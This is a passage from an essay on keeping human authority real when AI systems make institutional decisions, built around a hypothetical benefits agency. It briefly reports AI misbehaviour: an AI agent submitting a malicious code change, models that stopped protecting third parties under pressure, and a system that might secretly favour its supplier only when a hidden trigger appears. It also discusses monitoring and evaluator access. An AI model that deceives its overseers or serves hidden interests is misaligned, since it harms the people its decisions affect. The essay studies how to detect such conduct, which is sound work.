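The last row follows a proposal by Niu, who wants systems to list the material they used, the material they retrieved but excluded, and the passages they cut for length. Each exclusion would have a standard reason, such as "duplicate" or "too old". An auditor could then find patterns in the exclusions without access to the supplier's model. But if the AI agents never asked for the pain specialist's letter, the letter would not appear in any of the three lists. So the agency should also log every doctor a claimant mentions, and whether anyone wrote to that doctor.

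Medical privacy is a good reason not to publish these logs in full, but it does not require keeping them from everyone. Each claimant could see the entry for their own claim, the national auditor could see all of them, and the public could see totals for each class of claim. If the agency sent the auditor a copy every night, any entry rewritten later would no longer match the auditor's copy.

A public register of AI systems reveals less about individual decisions, but it helps people know what to ask about. Homeland Security's inventory is one such register. Froude could challenge the department's reasoning about the towers because the department had published it. To help detect a facade, a register would also have to list how many decisions each reviewer handles, how often reviewers change the outcome, and when an outsider last tested them.

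Other public records can fill some of the gaps. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on 14 interviews with experts, rates procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to obtain and moderately useful for detecting institutional drift. The most informative evidence, such as internal logs and automatically collected data on how a model behaves, is usually closed to outsiders. Suppose the benefits agency's contract expands from housing renewals to medical claims in the same year that its budget for training caseworkers disappears. That would be a good reason to demand the logs, though it would not prove that the director has lost control.

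### People who can speak

An engineer may know why a setting changed, and a caseworker may know that nobody opens the files, even if neither fact appears in any log. People like them need somewhere safe to report what they know. Gubler kept the secret, then revealed it in a book full of intimate medical detail, much of which voters did not need. Redstone's nurse told a relative who had a large personal interest in who controlled the companies.

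It would be better for doctors to report to a body with no stake in the result, such as the panel proposed for declaring an overseer incapable. A doctor could tell the panel that a president cannot work more than an hour a day, and would not have to name the disease. This would require an exception to medical confidentiality. The exception should be narrow, because leaders who expect their doctors to report them may avoid treatment.

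At the benefits agency, whistleblower protection would have to cover the supplier's employees as well as civil servants, and override confidentiality agreements when they report to the panel. It should also cover reports of facades that break no law, since an engineer cannot be expected to know how a court would classify the director's signature. The panel should treat a report as grounds for testing the director, because informants can be mistaken or, like Dauman and Herzer, have interests of their own. Whistleblowing also will not help with drift that nobody has noticed.

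### Evaluators on the inside

Some information should stay secret even from well-meaning outsiders. A list of what triggers a fraud investigation would help people cheat, and details of a security weakness could help an attacker. A supplier can also reasonably object to giving its rivals the design of its model. It has a much weaker case for hiding how long the director spends on each letter, because that reveals little about the technology.

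Evaluators who work inside an organisation can examine sensitive material without publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

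A METR review from October 2026 shows what inside access can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

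Readers who saw only the public version would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR could correct that impression without publishing the examples, by saying whether they had made its judgement more or less favourable. Any agreement that allows redactions should protect an evaluator's right to say this. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would know that the published evidence was more favourable than the full evidence.

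METR's review concerned the dangers of AI models, which an evaluator could assess well without learning who runs the company. To detect a facade, evaluators would also have to see what AI agents propose to executives and how often the executives change those proposals. This work would be closer to the agency audits that RAND is developing. At the benefits agency, evaluators would need access to both the supplier's settings and the director's office.

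Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements with the companies they examine. A legislature could give the benefits agency's examiner a fixed term, a budget the agency does not control, and a right of access that neither the agency nor the supplier can withdraw. Without these, the examiner would depend on the goodwill of the people being examined, much as Gubler depended on Mitterrand's.

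## Keeping human authority real

An outside examiner can establish that the benefits director has lost control of her agency, but it would be better to keep her from losing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory by Sterz and others that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if four conditions are met. The overseer must have the means to intervene (causal power), know enough to recognise when to do so (epistemic access), be in control of their own conduct, which exhaustion can prevent (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The director has the legal means to refuse any letter, but 3,000 letters a day are too many for her to meet the second condition, and probably the third.

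### Evidence and judgement of her own

The director's authority starts to weaken when everything she knows about a claim comes through the AI system. To prevent this, the agency can pay for information the system never handles. For the cost of five salaries, caseworkers could re-decide 100 random claims a day from the original records. They should also telephone some of the claimants' doctors, in case the AI agents never requested a letter from them. Wilson wanted a second channel like this, and one helped the software maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious change. Neither case shows how well such a channel works over several years.

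Even with good evidence, the director may read the recommendation first and then look only for reasons to agree with it. Writing down her own view before reading it prevents that, but doing so for ten claims would take more than three hours a day. She may also cling to a bad first view because she has put it in writing.

The evidence for this measure is indirect. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI software marked possible polyps. People may search less widely when software shows them where to look. But the experiment measured gaze, and a shorter path could also mean a more efficient search.

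### A short list of reserved decisions

The agency can also protect the director's attention by reserving a few decisions for her and no longer asking her to approve the rest. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI handled badly. They also liked checking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but that does little to protect students whose answers were harder or more tedious to grade. The workshops were small, and the findings describe how participants felt about the work, not how many errors they caught.

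If the director can spend four hours a day on decisions and each takes twenty minutes, the list of decisions reserved for the director can include at most twelve a day. That is enough for changes to the rules, major updates to the system, proposals to let it decide a new class of claims, and a few exceptional cases.

Some proposals would reserve far more decisions for human review. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes that US federal law define life-altering decisions made by AI and require an identifiable person to review them, with documented reasons for approving or disapproving. Almost any refusal of disability benefit could alter a life, and the agency's 100 daily refusals for chronic pain alone would occupy five reviewers. If a legislature passed such a law without paying for the reviewers, it would in effect be requiring agencies to make human review a facade.

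Whoever sorts the claims decides which ones reach the director, so an AI system could keep a difficult claim off the reserved list by describing it as routine. Caseworkers should therefore add some claims to the list at random, and claimants should be able to ask for theirs to be included.

### Rival advisers

A second AI system from a different developer makes it harder for one supplier to control which options the director sees. Under the same business pressures, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differed greatly in how often they stopped protecting third parties, so comparing the two systems' output can reveal what the first leaves out. The agency has to pay for the second system and for people to settle disagreements between the two.

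Suppose each system gets 5 per cent of the 3,000 letters wrong, and that two systems that are both wrong always agree.

| Overlap between the systems' errors | Disagreements a day | Wrong letters on which both agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 285 | 7 or 8 |
| Half of each system's errors shared | 150 | 75 |

If the two systems make errors independently, checking their disagreements would take 95 hours a day, the work of about fourteen caseworkers. If both systems learned from the same old files and share half their errors, the number of disagreements nearly halves, but ten times as many wrong letters go out unchallenged. A manager who watched only the number of disagreements would think the systems had improved, so the agency also needs caseworkers to check some letters on which the systems agree.

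### Refusals and loyalties

Officials stop refusing when refusing is worse for them than approving. At the benefits agency, a rejected letter should therefore go straight to a caseworker. Managers should not count rejections or the resulting backlog against anyone, and an official dismissed after refusing should be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. Lansing had no such protection. Such protection would also shelter stubborn or careless officials, so caseworkers should check a sample of rejections as well as approvals.

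These measures would not reveal an AI system that secretly serves its supplier. An outsider could test for this with pairs of cases that differ only in who gains, such as an invoice from the supplier and an identical one from a competitor. If the system shows no favour in 300 such pairs, the outsider can say with 95 per cent confidence that it favours the supplier in fewer than 1 per cent of similar cases. But if the system favours the supplier only when a particular name or date appears, any number of ordinary pairs could miss it. The outsider also needs access to the system's settings and a way to confirm that the tested version is the one deciding claims. Suppliers will resist some of this for commercial reasons, and the access creates a security risk.

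### Do people lose the skill?

All of these measures rely on people who can still judge a claim, and people may lose that ability once a machine does most of the judging. The best-known evidence, which Zhou reviews, is a 2025 study by Budzyń and others of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can become cancerous) or a cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months after.

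The 95 per cent confidence interval for that drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Zhou's main concern is that the two groups of patients may have differed. For example, fewer of the later patients were women. But men in the study were more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the later rate. Budzyń and others also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths.

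*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. A Norwegian trial has since pointed the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

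| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five more often, and two about as often. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI.

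These results may understate how much skill the benefits agency would lose, because doctors in both countries kept examining patients throughout. A caseworker who has not decided a claim for two years has had no such practice.

Two theoretical models suggest that recovery could become impossible. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people need existing capability and practice to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. Beyond a certain threshold in their model, people become irreversibly dependent on AI. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model knowledge that a whole community shares. In their model, good decisions combine this knowledge with the details of a case, and people add to it when they work things out for themselves. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can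 benefit everyone in this model, but very accurate AI discourages so much learning that the shared knowledge can fall past a tipping point. At the agency, the shared knowledge would be the caseworkers' guidance on chronic pain, which goes out of date if nobody decides the claims that would reveal its gaps. The agency cannot use either model to work out how close it is to such a point.

### Whether the agency could go back

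A transfer of decisions to AI is reversible if people could resume making those decisions soon enough to prevent serious harm, and if the institution would accept the losses from doing so. This requires more than the legal right to resume. Moon and Boudreaux say an institution must also maintain human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and the means for people to deliberate together.

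One proposal is that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in the groups that can settle a decision, at least in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how much legitimacy and reversibility each field needs. This would stop an institution from quietly abolishing its last human seats, but a facade could easily meet the requirement. A board with three human members would meet a minimum of three even if two of them always followed the AI system. The requirement would mean more if it counted only members who had sometimes held out in recorded disagreements with the system.

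The benefits agency might test whether it could restore human decision-making, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend, with a drill that switches the system off for one class of claims for a month. If the agency has kept 20 caseworkers who each work seven hours a day and spend twenty minutes on a claim, they can decide 420 claims a day. That would easily cover chronic pain claims. In a complete shutdown, the caseworkers could handle only 14 per cent of the agency's claims, and about 2,600 a day would join the backlog. A drill could also reveal problems that no calculation would, such as records that only the AI agents can find. It would delay some claimants' money, so the agency should start with a small class and continue existing payments.

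### Nepal's kings

Nepal shows how hard it can be to recover authority, even when the office-holder keeps the title and everyone knows who governs. In 1846 Jung Bahadur took power after a massacre of his rivals in Kathmandu. His family, the Ranas, made the office of prime minister hereditary and kept the kings largely confined to their palaces. During the 104 years this arrangement lasted, the royal family kept the throne and its sacred status, and the monarchy was closer to an open figurehead than a facade.

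In November 1950 King Tribhuvan escaped with most of his family to the Indian embassy. The Ranas crowned his three-year-old grandson, who had stayed behind, but India refused to recognise the child and flew Tribhuvan to Delhi. Fighters from the Nepali Congress, a party opposed to the Ranas, attacked from across the border. Negotiations in Delhi produced a settlement, and in February 1951 Tribhuvan returned and proclaimed the end of Rana rule, but the last Rana prime minister stayed in office, leading a coalition, until November.

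The king's title helped because it gave his allies a lawful ruler to restore. But he also needed a place beyond the Ranas' reach, a foreign power that would not accept a substitute, and an organised opposition. The benefits director would need similar things. If she objected to the AI system, a supplier with friends in the ministry could have her replaced by someone more compliant, much as the Ranas replaced Tribhuvan with a toddler. A court or auditor that rejected the new director's signature would then matter more than her legal rights.

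Restoring the office-holder also did not guarantee that the public could hold anyone to account. Nepal held its first parliamentary election in 1959. In December 1960 Tribhuvan's son, King Mahendra, dismissed the elected government and jailed its prime minister.

### When human review makes decisions worse

The strongest argument against protecting human authority is that people can make good decisions worse. The best-known evidence for this is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone that Wilson and colleagues cite in *Humanwashing*. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and found that humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to hurt performance where the AI was better and help where people were better.

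These experiments used systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so the average is now mostly of historical interest. The pattern behind it is more worrying, because AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. Later results are mixed. In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the less experienced doctors but not the experienced ones. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, adding a human tester to the automated classifier would have caught hardly any more of them. That comparison could not show a tester making the results worse, because it counted only dangerous commands and not safe ones the tester might have blocked.

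A careful reviewer can become harmful. Suppose a team of reviewers performs like the attentive reviewer in the earlier signal detection example, catching 80 per cent of the benefits system's errors and wrongly changing 1.05 per cent of its correct letters.

| Letters the system gets wrong | Wrong letters a day without review | Wrong letters a day with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 88 |
| 5% | 150 | 60 |
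| 1% | 30 | 37 |

Review does more harm than good once the system's error rate falls below about 1.3 per cent, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before. This calculation assumes that every change to a correct letter makes it wrong. If reviewers can only send letters to a caseworker for a second look, flagging a correct letter mostly causes delay. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although wrongly refusing a disabled person is usually worse than wrongly paying someone.

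One reply is that there are reasons besides accuracy to keep people in charge. The Stimson Center argues that AI is democratically legitimate only if its decisions stay under identifiable human authority and people can contest them. Another reason is that somebody has to be able to fix things if the system goes wrong.

The argument from legitimacy is weak for individual letters. At the 1 per cent error rate, review would produce seven more wrong letters a day, and few of the people who received them would be consoled to know that a human was responsible.

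The need to correct errors is a better argument for reviewing every letter. If the system's error rate sometimes jumped from 1 to 10 per cent, reviewing every letter would prevent about 212 wrong letters on each bad day. That would outweigh the harm review does on good days if more than about one day in thirty was bad. But if five caseworkers re-decided 100 random letters instead, they would find about ten errors on a bad day and one on a good day, without doing any damage on good days. The agency needs that audit, and a director with the power to act on it, more than it needs a reviewer for every letter.

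Legitimacy matters much more for the rules. A system can be 99 per cent accurate at applying a rule that most voters would reject. Greater accuracy cannot settle how much medical evidence a person in pain must produce, or who should lose out when records are missing, because these questions depend partly on what people owe one another. An AI system might still predict voters' considered views better than the director does, but if it got them wrong, voters would need someone with real authority whom they could replace.

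### Saying openly that the machine decides

If human review of ordinary claims adds nothing, the agency could stop pretending to do it. The legislature would authorise the AI system to decide named classes of claims within stated limits, and each decision letter would say that the system had this authority. For example, the system might be allowed to grant any claim but to refuse one only if two independent systems agreed. The law would also name the person who sets the rules, give claimants an appeal to a human with time to read the file, and require an outside body to measure errors. The Stimson Center has proposed public inventories of government AI that would list each system's decision criteria, known limitations and routes of appeal. These would help claimants check that the limits were applied.

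This would free the director to work on the rules and the reserved cases. The arrangement is acknowledged delegation if she can change how the system decides. Otherwise she is an open figurehead, and the legislature has to control the system by other means.

Openness has drawbacks. People in the UK survey experiment by Wuttke and colleagues trusted government less when they read that officials could not understand an AI system or do without it, so an agency that admits this may lose support to one that pretends to be in control. Some laws also require a human decision, and admitting that the system decides does not exempt an agency from them. The limits on the system's authority may also loosen each time it does well. An authorisation that expires after two years unless the legislature renews it would force a debate, but the legislature can credibly threaten to let it lapse only if the agency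 could manage without the system.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, and they point to self-driving cars. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases, but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson said that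 Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable for many specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

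Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that he wanted "people to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", though neither he nor Altman named Anthropic.

In a speech on 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, Pope Leo XIV said that some decisions must never be delegated, and that those about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed and responsible" human control (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He called machines tools, and warned that giving them legal personhood could leave people who are harmed to deal with a faceless entity. He thought that many of the right ethical principles were already known, and that it was more urgent for institutions,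 especially international ones, to put them into practice.

Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing society over to AI, but it is harder to say what counts as handing it over. Under Amodei's distinction, deciding one benefit claim looks like a task, but a system that decides 3,000 a day also settles, in practice, how much evidence of pain is enough, which is closer to governing. The distinction works at the agency only if people set that standard and can change it. Altman's and Wang's remarks are too general to show whether a director who signs every letter would satisfy them. If her decisions fall within the areas Leo named, she would fail his test, because she cannot exercise informed control over letters she has not read.
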